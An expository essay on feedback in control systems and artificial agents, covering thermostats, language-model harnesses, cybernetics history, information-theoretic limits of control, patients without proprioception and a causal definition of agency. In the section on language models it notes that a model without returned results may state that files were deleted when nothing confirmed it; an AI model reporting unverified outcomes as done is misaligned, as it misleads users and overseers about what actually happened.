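# Feedback from the consequences of action: what artificial agents lose without it

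## What it means for consequences to feed back into an agent

Feedback occurs when the results of an action return to whatever acted, in a form that can change what it does next. Engineers have built machines that use feedback since antiquity, physiologists use it to explain how a body keeps its temperature steady, and artificial intelligence researchers rely on it both to train programs and to let them work through long tasks. An artificial agent (here, any artificial system that selects actions, however simple) may receive no information about what followed its action, or it may receive that information during one task and keep none of it for the next. Whether it can still pursue a goal and correct its own mistakes depends on which kind of feedback it lacks.

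### A timer and a thermostat

Two identical houses have identical boilers. In the first, a timer fires the boiler for a set number of minutes every hour. This is *open-loop* control, because the timer's actions do not depend on the observed results of its earlier actions. In the second, a thermostat measures the living-room temperature and fires the boiler whenever it falls below a target of 20 °C. This is *closed-loop* control, or feedback, because the temperature measured after each firing affects when the thermostat fires the boiler again.

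Suppose the installer chose a timer setting that keeps the first house 15 degrees warmer than the air outside. When it is 5 °C outdoors, both living rooms are at 20 °C. Then a cold front lowers the outdoor temperature to −5 °C. The timer runs the boiler exactly as before, so the first house settles at 10 °C. The thermostat runs its boiler for longer, so the second house stays near 20 °C if its boiler is powerful enough. The cold front is a *disturbance*, meaning any influence on the outcome that the agent did not choose.

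A third design puts the thermometer on the outside wall and uses a fixed formula to lengthen the firing time as the outdoor air gets colder. This is *feedforward*: acting on a measured or predicted disturbance without observing the result of the action. With a good formula, the third house stays as warm through the cold front as the second. Suppose the outdoor air then returns to 5 °C and someone leaves a window open, so that the house loses heat twice as fast. The open window does not change the outdoor reading, so the firing time stays the same and the room drops to 12.5 °C. Feedforward is easy to mistake for feedback because both use a sensor. Many practical controllers combine them, using feedforward for most of the correction and feedback to remove the remaining error.

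Each controller follows a *policy*, a fixed or learned rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does. If *u* is the heating, *t* the time of day, *d* the outdoor temperature, *y* the room temperature and *r* the target, then the timer's policy is *u = f(t)*, the feedforward policy is *u = f(d)* and the thermostat's is *u = f(r − y)*. Only the thermostat's policy contains *y*, the quantity that the heating changes. Open-loop designs can still do well where disturbances are few or predictable.

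A feedback loop always responds to a particular quantity. A thermostat in the living room responds to the air temperature there. The bedroom upstairs may be freezing, but the heating runs open loop with respect to that room because the thermostat doesn't measure its temperature.

### Three loops that often get confused

After ten winters the thermostat responds to a cold evening exactly as it did in its first week. It has a *within-task loop*: results alter what the agent does next in the same task, while its learned parameters, if it has any, stay fixed. (Learned parameters are the numbers inside a program that training has set.)

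In a *learning loop*, results change the agent's parameters, and so its behaviour in later tasks. For example, a program might choose which of two headlines a news site shows to each visitor, record whether the visitor clicks, and adjust its estimate of each headline's appeal. Each task is a single choice, so the program cannot correct itself partway through, but it still improves over thousands of visitors.

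In a *human-run loop*, people observe the results and change the system from outside. For example, a heating timer has no feedback loop of its own, but a householder who comes home to a cold room and resets the timer provides one.

A system can have any of these without the others.

| System | Within-task loop | Learning loop | Human-run loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater on a timer that nobody resets | No | No | No |
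| Heater on a thermostat | Yes: room temperature changes the firing | No | No |
| Chatbot that answers one question and stops | No | No | No |
| Chatbot with tools, for example one that can run the code it writes | Yes: each result can change the next step | No | No |
| Headline program that learns by trial and error | No: each task is a single choice | Yes: clicks change its estimates | No |
| Chatbot without tools that its developer retrains after complaints | No | No | Yes: staff read the complaints and retrain it |

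The last row is a borderline case because retraining also changes learned parameters. It belongs under the human-run loop because results change the parameters only through staff, who decide what to collect, what counts as a fault and when to train. If they stop, the chatbot doesn't change. Real products usually combine rows. A commercial coding assistant, for example, has tools and a developer who retrains it. The claim that a chatbot "learns from its mistakes" could therefore refer to any of the three loops, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

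### How a language model fits in

The chatbots in the table run on language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the *weights*. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the function predicts text well, and developers then usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Once a company releases the model, the weights normally stay fixed, but the *context* keeps changing. The context is the text the model takes as input for its next output, and it consists of the user's request, any documents that came with it, and the model's own earlier outputs. The model produces a word or part of a word, the software adds this to the context, and the model computes the next piece from the lengthened text.

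By itself, such a model only produces text. The *harness* is the software around it that runs its actions and returns the results to its context. If the model writes a command that tests a computer program, the harness runs the command and copies any error messages into the context, where they affect what the model writes next. The model's weights don't change during this process. The within-task loop of a language-model agent therefore runs through the harness, and a programmer could break it by deleting the code that copies the results back.

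Even without a harness, the model has a loop of a sort, because it reads its own earlier output at every step, but this loop does not carry the consequences of its actions. Suppose a model writes a command to delete some old files and nothing returns the result. The files may disappear, or they may remain because the disk is locked. The context is identical either way, so the model assigns the same probabilities to everything it might write next. It may well write that the files are gone, because text of this kind usually continues that way.

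A result feeds back into a model only if a different result would have put something different into its context. A timer that counts how long it has run the boiler also acts on a record of its own behaviour, but the count is the same whether the room is warm or cold. A model that rereads its own output can still find a fault visible in the text, such as a slip in a sum. To find out what a command did to a disk, it needs information from the disk or from a user who reports that the files are still there.

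The harness also determines which consequences the agent gets feedback on. If it returns only a message that a deletion command ran without errors, the agent can't tell from that message whether the command deleted the files the user wanted gone.

### Purpose as negative feedback

People built feedback devices long before they had a theory of feedback. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of these devices, starts with a water clock that Ktesibios built in Alexandria in the third century BC. The clock kept its water at a constant level much as the float valve in a modern toilet tank does. In 1788 James Watt used spinning weights to cut the steam supply whenever an engine ran too fast.

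The proposal that purpose itself might be an arrangement of this kind came out of the Second World War. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to an attempt by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of systems that act to reduce the difference between the current state and a desired one. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth wrote up the idea in a short paper that became a founding text of cybernetics, a field concerned with complex systems, which flourished into the 1960s.

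In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour by what an observer can see from outside, regardless of what the object is made of. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition, but a clock does not, even though someone designed it for a purpose, because its movement heads towards no specific final condition. They wrote that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back." Feedback is negative when the object's distance from the goal at a given time, its margin of error, controls its behaviour and restrains movements that would otherwise go past the goal. Positive feedback adds to the original signal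 instead of correcting it.

The same paper then describes purposeful behaviour without feedback. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that a nerve signal would probably not have time to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles before the strike is over. The snake aims the strike at the frog, but the strike runs open loop once it begins. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a doctoral thesis on purpose in living things, reconciles the two passages by distinguishing a weak and a strong sense of "feedback". In Nahas's reading, a signal from the goal sets off all purposeful behaviour, but such signals go on steering the behaviour only in the narrower class that the 1943 paper calls "teleological". This reading seems right, since the paper asks only for signals from the goal "at some time", but it makes the claim much weaker than the bold sentence suggests.

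The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the 1943 definition of purposefulness was far too broad. He offered counterexamples in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950), which Nahas retells. Under the definition, a roulette wheel becomes purposeful when a weight is added to it, and a clock becomes purposeful if it happens to break down at midnight on 1 January, because each device then reaches a definite final condition.

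Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science. In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, they complained that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper. According to Nahas, they accepted that the weighted roulette wheel counts as purposeful and widened their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, with the wheel and the compass needle as examples. They insisted that an observer must be able to recognise purpose from the act alone, without speculating about the structure of whatever performs it. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a human being or a mechanism was steering.

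The reply is persuasive about the car because the man can dodge. If he jumps to the left, the car turns left. But if someone moves the hands of Taylor's stopped clock to half past three, they stay there. An end state is therefore poor evidence of a goal. The response to a disturbance is much better evidence, though it isn't conclusive, because a compass needle also swings back to north after a push.

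Another complaint, which Nahas takes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, is that the cybernetic account confuses serving a purpose with carrying one out. The householder, for instance, chose the thermostat's 20 °C target. That dispute is about where a goal comes from, and one need not settle it to ask whether behaviour stays on the goal once it is set.

### Keeping a goal and correcting an error

An agent *sustains a goal* if the goal still governs its behaviour and the outcome stays near the goal despite disturbances. The first condition means that a different goal would have led to correspondingly different actions. Turning the thermostat down to 17 makes the boiler fire less, whereas a compass has no setting to change. Formal definitions of agency use a related test of how a system would respond if its actions had different consequences. A room that stays warm when nothing disturbs it is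 little evidence that the second condition holds.

An agent can pursue a goal, receive feedback from its actions and still fail. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots. The overshoot produces a stronger signal in the opposite direction, so the machine overshoots again by more, and the growing swings make it miss. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. The patient shows no obvious trouble at rest, but when the patient tries to lift a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. In both cases the goal governs the behaviour throughout and feedback is present, but nothing damps the feedback enough.

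An agent that carries out a fixed plan can fail in a similar way. It keeps its original goal, but a disturbance prevents the plan from achieving it. *Goal drift*, the gradual departure of an agent's behaviour from the goal it was given, is a failure of the first condition, and it may go unnoticed as long as the outcomes happen to look right.

*Correcting an error* also has two senses. An agent corrects an error within the task if it changes its later actions to undo or reduce the damage. It corrects the error for good if it becomes less likely to make the same error in later tasks. A language-model agent that reads a failed test and repairs its program has corrected the error within the task, but it may make the same mistake in a new conversation, where the context no longer contains the test. A harness that saves notes and puts them into later contexts can carry some corrections over without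 changing the weights. The headline program, by contrast, can do nothing about the visitor who has just ignored a headline, but it will show that headline less often from then on.

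## A controller that cannot observe what it controls

A heating timer can run for years without serious trouble, but a driver who shuts their eyes will leave the road within seconds. Both act without information about the results. They differ in what happens to a small error that nobody corrects, which a model with one line of arithmetic can show.

### Amplified errors and damped errors

Let *x(t)* be the distance between some quantity and its target at step *t*, so that the target is 0. At every step the controller adds a correction *u(t)*, and a random disturbance *w(t)* adds an error of its own:

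*x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)*

The disturbances average zero, are independent of one another and have a standard deviation, or spread (the typical distance from the average), of 0.1. The number *a* determines how an uncorrected error changes. If *a* is 1.2, the error grows by a fifth at each step, just as a broomstick balanced on a palm falls faster the further it leans, and if *a* is 0.5, the error halves at each step.

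If the system starts at *x* = 0 with *a* = 1.2, a controller that receives no observations can do no better than leave *u* at zero. A sequence of corrections chosen in advance shifts every possible path by the same amount, which moves the average but doesn't narrow the spread. Each old disturbance keeps growing, and after *n* steps the variance (the square of the spread) is 0.01·(1 + 1.44 + 1.44² + … + 1.44ⁿ⁻¹). The spread is 0.92 after 10 steps, 5.8 after 20 and about 220 after 40.

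If the controller observes *x* and applies *u* = −1.2·*x*, it cancels the inherited error exactly, leaving only the newest disturbance. The spread then stays at 0.1 for as long as the controller runs.

With *a* = 0.5 and no observation, the same sum converges, and the spread settles near 0.115. Perfect feedback would reduce it to 0.1, an improvement that may not justify the price of a sensor. The need for feedback depends on whether the world amplifies errors or damps them. At the boundary, *a* = 1, each error persists without growing, so the spread after *n* steps is 0.1 times the square root of *n*.

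The house heated on a timer damps temperature errors because a cooler room loses heat more slowly. After the cold front, this damping limited the error but didn't remove it. Programs that learn by copying an expert can instead amplify their errors, since one mistake may lead to situations where further mistakes are more likely.

### What one bit of observation is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put a ceiling on how much observation can add to control. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If a system is in state *x* with probability *p(x)*, its entropy in bits is

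H(X) = −Σ p(x)·log₂ p(x)

This is 0 when the state is certain, 1 for a fair coin and 2 for four equally likely states. Write C for the action that the controller selects. The mutual information between the state and the action is

I(X;C) = H(X) + H(C) − H(X,C)

where H(X,C) is the entropy of the pair taken together. It is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero if the controller acts blindly. Finally, let ΔH be the entropy of the state before the action minus its entropy afterwards. The theorem is

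ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Each bit that a controller gathers can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what a blind controller could remove.

The paper's simplest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. Suppose the two states are equally likely and the target is 0. A blind controller removes 0 bits of uncertainty, because the state is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not the controller flips it. Choosing at random doesn't help either, and a separate theorem in the paper shows that this is true of blind control in general. A controller that observes the state removes the full bit of uncertainty, because it flips a 1 and leaves a 0, so the final state is always 0.

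The example depends on the actions available. Flipping only swaps the two states, so it leaves the uncertainty unchanged. If the controller also had a reset action, which puts the system in state 0 from either starting state, it could remove the whole bit of uncertainty without observing the state. Reset brings different starting points together in one step, while damping does so gradually.

The proof of this ceiling treats a controller that has made an observation as a blind controller that starts with less uncertainty. The observation lowers the average uncertainty from H(X) to H(X) − I(X;C), and the action can then remove at most ΔH_open more. The best blind action for the narrowed set of possibilities may be poor for the original set, so Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, define ΔH_open as the largest reduction that any blind action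 achieves from any starting distribution.

The correction matters even in small cases. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. One lever moves a ball from box 2 to box 1 and otherwise leaves it in place. Another lever moves a ball from box 3 or 4 to box 1, but also moves a ball from box 1 to box 3 and from box 2 to box 4. Pulling either lever blindly removes only half a bit of uncertainty. If the controller can observe one bit, whether the ball is in the first two boxes or the last two, it can choose the lever that puts the ball in box 1 every time. This removes 2 bits, more than the 1.5 that the theorem would allow if ΔH_open referred only to the original distribution. With the corrected definition, ΔH_open is 1 bit and the limit is exactly 2.

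Sensors can also be wrong. In the two-state example, a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the controller removes only 0.53. With a sensor that is always wrong, the controller still removes the full bit, because the readings are perfectly informative, but if it treats them as correct it always ends up in state 1. Low entropy makes the outcome predictable but doesn't ensure that the controller reaches the target. Touchette and Lloyd accept this and treat the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control.

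The theorem also applies to a chaotic system, the logistic map, in which each value follows from the last by *xₙ₊₁ = r·xₙ·(1 − xₙ)*. For many values of *r* near 4, two almost identical starting points soon lead to unrelated values. The controller may only make small changes to *r*. Every available setting stretches a small interval of possible values, so a blind controller can at best choose the setting that stretches it least, and its ΔH_open is negative. To hold the state steady, the controller must gain at least as many bits from observation at each step as the stretching adds to the uncertainty about the state.

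In one simulation, Touchette and Lloyd used a controller to hold a system near an unstable point at about 0.736, where small errors grow by a factor of about 1.5 (0.59 bits) per step. The controller kept the state close to this target from step 50 to step 150, and the irregular swings returned as soon as it was switched off. By the theorem, a controller whose sensor reports values to within 0.001 cannot hold this system inside an interval narrower than about 0.0015. In simulations of about 10,000 paths for each of four targets, no result violated the limit. The results came close to it when the sensor rounded its readings to a grid, and less close when the sensor added random noise.

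### Many steps instead of one

The theorem covers a single action, whereas most control involves many. A multi-step version adds up the information from every step to limit the total improvement, but Bania (2019), in *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, calls it "very weak". It guarantees only that some strategy stays within the summed limit. Other strategies may exceed it because the sum leaves out correlations between earlier measurements and the present action.

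Repeated observations also overlap, so two thermometer readings taken a second apart contain hardly more information than one. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (Cao and Feito, 2012) shows that for a physical system under repeated control, an observation reduces entropy only by the information that is new given all the earlier control actions. The paper describes the general theory as still incomplete, particularly for other measures of performance such as power.

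Bania gives a broader but looser bound. For any cost function that depends on the final state, a strategy's advantage over the best open-loop plan is at most some non-decreasing function of the mutual information between the actions and the system's path, and that function is zero when the information is zero. This alone is close to a definition, since Bania classes a strategy as open loop exactly when the information is zero. The more substantial claim is that, under additional conditions, the advantage grows at most in proportion to the information.

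One of Bania's examples shows that a controller may have to act to get any useful information. The state starts at 1, the target is 0 and the controller has two moves. It chooses a number *u* for each move, and the state changes by either *u* or −*u*. The sign is the same for both moves, but the controller doesn't know which it is. If both signs are equally likely, a controller that can't observe the state does best by leaving it unchanged, with an error of 1. A controller that can observe the state learns the sign only by changing the state, but any nonzero first move is enough, and the second move can then cancel the whole error.

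The data-rate theorem gives the exact minimum rate at which information must flow from sensor to controller to keep an amplifying linear system within bounds in the long run. *Control Under Communication Constraints* (Tatikonda and Mitter, 2004) proves a standard form of the theorem. With one unstable quantity, the rate must exceed log₂ *a* bits per step, which is about 0.26 in the numerical example at the start, where *a* = 1.2.

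Suppose the controller knows only that *x* lies in an interval. One step later the interval is 1.2 times as wide. A message of *R* bits can identify which of 2ᴿ equal pieces contains *x*, which divides the width by 2ᴿ. The uncertainty stays bounded only if 2ᴿ is greater than 1.2. One yes-or-no answer every three steps is enough, because the interval grows by a factor of 1.73 in that time and the answer halves it. One answer every four steps is not enough, because the interval then grows by a factor of 2.07. When *a* is below 1, the logarithm is negative and no observation is necessary, which agrees with the spread of 0.115 above.

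A quarter of a bit per step is very little, but the theorem gives only the minimum rate needed to keep the error from growing without limit. A controller that receives just over that minimum may still leave errors far larger than 0.1. The theorem also assumes that the controller has the value of *a* and makes the best possible use of every message.

### What a controller must contain

People who argue that a good controller must contain a model of the world often cite two older results. Both are true, but they prove less than their names suggest.

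The internal model principle, from a 1976 paper of that name by Francis and Wonham, concerns disturbances with a pattern. Suppose a steady push of 0.5 is added to the random noise in the amplifying example. The controller *u* = −1.2·*x* cancels only the error carried over from the previous step, so *x* now averages 0.5. One remedy is to also subtract a running total *z*, which grows by 0.2·*x* at each step. The total stops drifting only when *x* averages zero, and by then *z* has reached 0.5 and cancels the push. The running total acts as a model of the disturbance because it also stays constant unless something changes it.

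Francis and Wonham proved that this kind of duplication is unavoidable in linear systems. A feedback controller that completely removes a patterned error, and keeps doing so when the system's parameters shift slightly, must contain a copy of the process that generates the pattern. If the disturbance is a sine wave, the controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency.

However, the copy is of the disturbance, not of the system being controlled. The running total still eliminates the push if its builder changes the feedback multiplier from 1.2 to 1.0, so the controller doesn't need an accurate value of *a*. The principle also doesn't apply to controllers that are allowed to leave a small error. The controller must still observe the system, because without readings of *x* it has nothing to add to the total.

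Conant and Ashby (1970) published the good regulator theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Their regulator responds to the states of a system, and the outcome depends on both the state and the response. They proved that any regulator that minimizes the entropy of the outcome without unnecessary complexity gives one definite response to each state instead of responding at random. "Model" in the title means only this mapping from states to responses.

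By that standard, *u* = −1.2·*x* is a model, and so is a controller that always applies the reset action to the two-state system, because a constant response is also a mapping. The theorem doesn't show that a regulator must predict anything, represent how the system works or learn from experience. It also uses entropy to measure success, which is a problem because a heater that holds a room at exactly 40 °C scores as well as one that holds it at 20 °C.

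A model that predicts does become valuable when observations are missing or late, but the reason is practical and depends on the system.

### When feedback is unnecessary or harmful

Feedback can correct a disturbance only after it has had some effect, but feedforward can prevent that effect. In the numerical example, if an instrument measures each disturbance just before it strikes and the controller applies *u* = −*w*, then *x* stays at exactly 0 even though the controller never observes it. Feedback leaves a spread of 0.1.

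Suppose the instrument is imperfect and leaves a random error with a hundredth of the original spread. When *a* is 0.5, the resulting spread never exceeds 0.0012, and feedforward is good enough indefinitely. When *a* is 1.2, the spread is 0.06 after 20 steps but 2.2 after 40. A hundredfold improvement in accuracy delays the same failure by about 25 steps. Accurate feedforward can therefore suffice if the world damps errors or if the task ends quickly, as with the snake whose strike is too fast to correct.

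Feedback can also make matters worse, most directly when the controller reacts too strongly. With *u* = −*k*·*x*, where *k* is the gain, the error at the next step is (*a* − *k*) times the present one plus new noise. When *a* is 0.5 and *k* is 1.6, that factor is −1.1, so each correction overshoots the target and leaves a larger error on the other side. The spread reaches 1.45 after 20 steps and keeps rising, whereas it would have settled at 0.115 if the controller had done nothing.

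A controller should also correct less when its readings are noisy. If *a* is 0.5 and the sensor's own errors have a spread of 0.2, a controller that applies *u* = −0.5 times the reading, without allowing for those errors, produces a spread of 0.141, again worse than no control. Touchette and Lloyd show that, for a single correction, if the state has variance *P* and the sensor's error has variance *N*, the controller should correct only the fraction *P*/(*P* + *N*) of what it reads, or half when the two variances are equal. Bania arrives at the same fraction by minimising the average squared error. The variance that remains, *PN*/(*P* + *N*), is always smaller than *P*, so a noisy observation still helps if the controller gives it the right weight.

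Delay is a less obvious danger, because a controller that works perfectly with prompt readings can fail when the same readings arrive one step later. Suppose that *a* = 1.2 again, there is no noise, and the controller applies *u(t)* = −1.2·*x(t−1)*. An error of 1 appears when the previous reading was 0, so the controller does nothing at first and the error grows to 1.2. The controller then subtracts 1.2 in response to the original error, leaving 0.24. At the next step it responds to the old reading of 1.2 by subtracting 1.44, which drives *x* to −1.15. The swings peak at 1.2, −1.67, 2.26 and −2.96, and keep growing, like those of the light-chasing machine that Rosenblueth and colleagues described.

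Delay can also destabilise a system that is stable without control. When *a* is 0.5, a gain of 1.2 is stronger than necessary, but the spread stays at 0.14 if the readings are prompt. If they arrive one step late, the errors grow without limit.

A lower gain can keep the errors bounded in the amplifying system with a one-step delay. Any gain between 0.2 and 1 does so, and the best, a little under 0.6, gives a spread of 0.19. Prediction reduces the spread further, to 0.156. The controller uses the old reading and its own last correction to estimate the present state as 1.2·*x(t−1)* + *u(t−1)*, then acts on that estimate. The only part left uncorrected is noise that has not yet shown up in any reading.

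The table gives the spread of *x* after 20 steps.

| Controller | World amplifies errors (*a* = 1.2) | World damps errors (*a* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No observation | 5.8 and growing | 0.115 |
| Prompt feedback, *u* = −*a*·*x(t)* | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Feedback one step late, *u* = −*a*·*x(t−1)* | 1.15 and growing | 0.122 |
| Feedback one step late, with prediction | 0.156 | 0.112 |
| Prompt feedback that is too strong (factor −1.1) | 1.45 and growing | 1.45 and growing |

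Even late feedback is much better than none over these 20 steps in the amplifying world, but it is slightly worse than none in the damping world.

### People who cannot feel where their limbs are

A few people have lost this kind of feedback from their bodies. Proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving, depends on large nerve fibres that run from the muscles, joints and skin. Illness can destroy these fibres and leave the nerves that drive the muscles intact. People with this damage can still move, but they don't know what their movements have done unless they look.

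A man known in the literature as IW lost proprioception and touch below the neck at 19, after a viral infection. At first he could make no controlled movements, although his muscles worked normally. He taught himself to move again over several years. GL, a woman with a similar illness, lost sensation from the mouth down. *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements* (Miall, Kitchen and colleagues, 2018) reports that she never regained the ability to walk unaided and gave up trying because it demanded so much of her. Both had learned to move normally before they fell ill, unlike animals that researchers deprive of feedback during learning.

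Miall, Haggard and Cole (2017), in *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man*, tested how well IW could control his wrist when a board hid his hand. They first asked him to swing it back and forth between two lights. When the lights were 30, 45 and 60 degrees apart, his movements averaged 46, 44 and 80 degrees. The distance between the lights still influenced his movements, but they matched it only roughly.

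In the next test, the experimenter moved IW's hand to a random angle that he could neither see nor feel, and IW then tried to reach a target 25 degrees to one side of centre. His average error was only 5.1 degrees, close to the 4.8 that other researchers had found in people with normal proprioception on a very similar task. The recordings show that on many trials he moved towards the centre of the wrist's range before going to the target, which may explain his accuracy. If he could reach the centre from any starting angle, he didn't need to know that angle, because a movement of the right size would then take him from the centre to the target. Moving to the centre first works like the reset action in the two-state example.

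Miall and colleagues then told him to go straight to the target in a single movement. His average error rose to 8.6 degrees, and the spread of his errors rose from 5.0 to 13.9 degrees. The targets in this test were at different angles, so the instruction may not account for the whole difference. Even so, the result fits the idea that his accuracy depended on the detour.

A longer experiment comes close to measuring *a*. IW made sequences of 55 movements among nine targets without seeing his hand, so errors could carry over from one movement to the next. For each target, the researchers fitted a line that predicted the error at the end of a movement from the error at its start. A slope of 1 means the whole starting error carries over, and a slope of 0 means none of it does.

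IW's slope averaged 0.75 across all the targets, against 0.33 for seven people with normal proprioception who couldn't see their hands either. For most targets IW's slope averaged 0.95, and at one of these the final errors were about 50% larger than the starting errors. The slope averaged only 0.26 at the two most extreme targets, and it also tended to be low at the centre.

Recordings of muscle activity showed that IW reached the extreme targets by contracting one muscle group hard while the opposing group stayed almost inactive. The researchers suggest that the mechanics of the joint then bring the wrist to much the same angle from any starting point. He had found the few positions where his body reduces errors. *The complementary dominance hypothesis* (Kitchen, Dexheimer and colleagues, 2024) similarly cites evidence from people without proprioception that an arm's ability to hold its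 position against unexpected forces depends partly on open-loop control.

IW knew the target throughout these tests and told the experimenter when he believed he had reached it. Without feedback, the goal still governed his behaviour, but the outcome no longer stayed near it.

*The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping* (Stone and Gonzalez, 2015) summarises a 1982 study of GO, a man whose nerves were damaged after influenza. Guided by sight, he could tap his fingers, wave his hands, trace shapes and press with different levels of force on request. After about 30 seconds without sight or touch, he could no longer do these things. His hands were of little use to him in daily life, even though he could perform these simple movements in the laboratory.

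Vision can replace much of the missing feedback. Miall and colleagues asked IW, GL and a third patient, WL, to move a handle towards a target while a robot pushed it sideways with a force that increased with the speed of the movement. The patients couldn't see their hands, but a cursor on a screen showed where the handle was. All three corrected their errors from one trial to the next, so they could learn to counter a force without feeling the arm it acted on. With the cursor visible, they could report the direction of the force as well as other people could, but without it they needed a stronger force to tell the direction.

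Where vision isn't enough, IW relies on planning. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* (Torres, Cole and Poizner, 2014) reports that he plans every action deliberately and uses mental imagery to keep track of where his limbs should be. The controller that fills a gap in its readings with a prediction does something similar. For IW, this takes constant attention. Even sitting upright requires thought, and a head cold is enough to send him to bed because, according to the paper, he cannot move if he cannot think.

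## Defining an agent by how it would respond to different consequences

A thermostat can't tell an experimenter which target it is trying to reach, as IW could, so any test of whether it has a goal must rely on behaviour. Rosenblueth and colleagues classified systems by their observed behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

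One of their examples is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. It isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost. Rosenblueth and Wiener classed the compass needle as passively purposeful, but this definition excludes it because it would still swing north if doing so had some other result.

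### A mouse on an icy floor

Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for drawing causal graphs. In such a graph, an arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first while holding everything else fixed changes the second.

Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right (*D*). Because the floor is icy, its final position (*X*) matches its choice with probability *p* = 0.75, and otherwise it slides to the opposite square. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The payoff (*U*) is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The graph is *D* → *X* → *U*.

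A mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. Going left succeeds only 30% of the time, so a mouse that knows the odds goes right.

This graph describes the mouse in only one world. To represent others, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a *mechanism* variable, marked with a tilde, which sets how that variable depends on the ones before it. Here X̃ is the slip probability *p*, Ũ is the cheese probability *q* and D̃ is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter then changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether another responds:

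1. Change *q* from 0.9 to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. Going right now succeeds 30% of the time, and the mouse's rule switches to left. This gives an arrow from Ũ to D̃.
2. Restore *q* and change *p* to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. Going right again succeeds only 30% of the time, and the rule switches. This gives an arrow from X̃ to D̃.
3. Restore *p* and change the mouse's rule. The ice and the cheese stay as they were, so no arrows run the other way.

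Changing *p* and *q* together would hide both effects, because the two reversals cancel and going right succeeds 70% of the time again.

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it values only one of them for its own sake. To find out which, the experimenter delivers cheese half the time wherever the mouse ends up. The probability of slipping then no longer affects the payoff, so the mouse stops responding to it, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The payoff has no further effects for the experimenter to remove, so it counts as the mouse's goal.

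As a last check that *D* is a decision, the experimenter can place the mouse in a random square regardless of its choice. The mouse's rule for choosing should then stop changing with the cheese's location. If it still changes, something other than the consequences of the choice is causing the change.

The mouse can respond only if it can find out about each change. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeated trials, in which the change applies every time and the mouse learns from earlier trials until its rule settles, so the test detects a learning loop. If the experimenter moves the cheese on just one trial once the rule has settled, the mouse goes right as usual and probably misses it.

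Telling a person that the cheese has moved may be enough to make them change their plan before they act on it. The definition therefore requires some route by which information about new consequences can reach the policy, but that route doesn't strictly have to be feedback from action.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph, but the proof assumes that agents always respond in the best possible way and never switch without a reason. A real animal may fail to respond just because it learns slowly. The change may also be too small to justify a new rule. If *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.8, going right still succeeds 65% of the time, so even an ideal mouse keeps its rule.

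### The thermostat, the table and the frozen network

Suppose someone replaces the boiler from the first section with a unit that cools the room. When the temperature drops below 20 °C, the thermostat switches the unit on, the room gets colder and the unit keeps running. The thermostat's sensor and within-task loop still work, but its rule is now wrong and it cannot change that rule. It can correct for a disturbance to the temperature, but not for a change in what its own action does. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat on its own is not an agent.

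The same reasoning applies to a lookup table, although they don't discuss one. A table that lists one action for each temperature fails the test, however many rows it has, because its rows stay the same when the effects of the actions change.

The answer is less clear if the table also takes recent results as input. One row might switch the unit off whenever it has been running and the room has got colder. Swapping the boiler for a cooler would then change the system's behaviour within minutes, even though every row stays the same. The policy hasn't changed if it is defined as a rule from the whole record to an action, but it has if it is defined as a rule from the present temperature alone.

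An appendix to *Discovering Agents* redraws a *bandit algorithm* in a similar way. Such an algorithm, like the headline program from the first section, repeatedly chooses among options and receives a reward for each choice. Kenton and colleagues draw two rounds, with arrows from the first choice and its reward to the policy in the second round. They then treat the first round as part of the mechanisms. The policy now responds to how rewards depend on choices, so the algorithm counts as an agent, even though its code is as fixed as the table.

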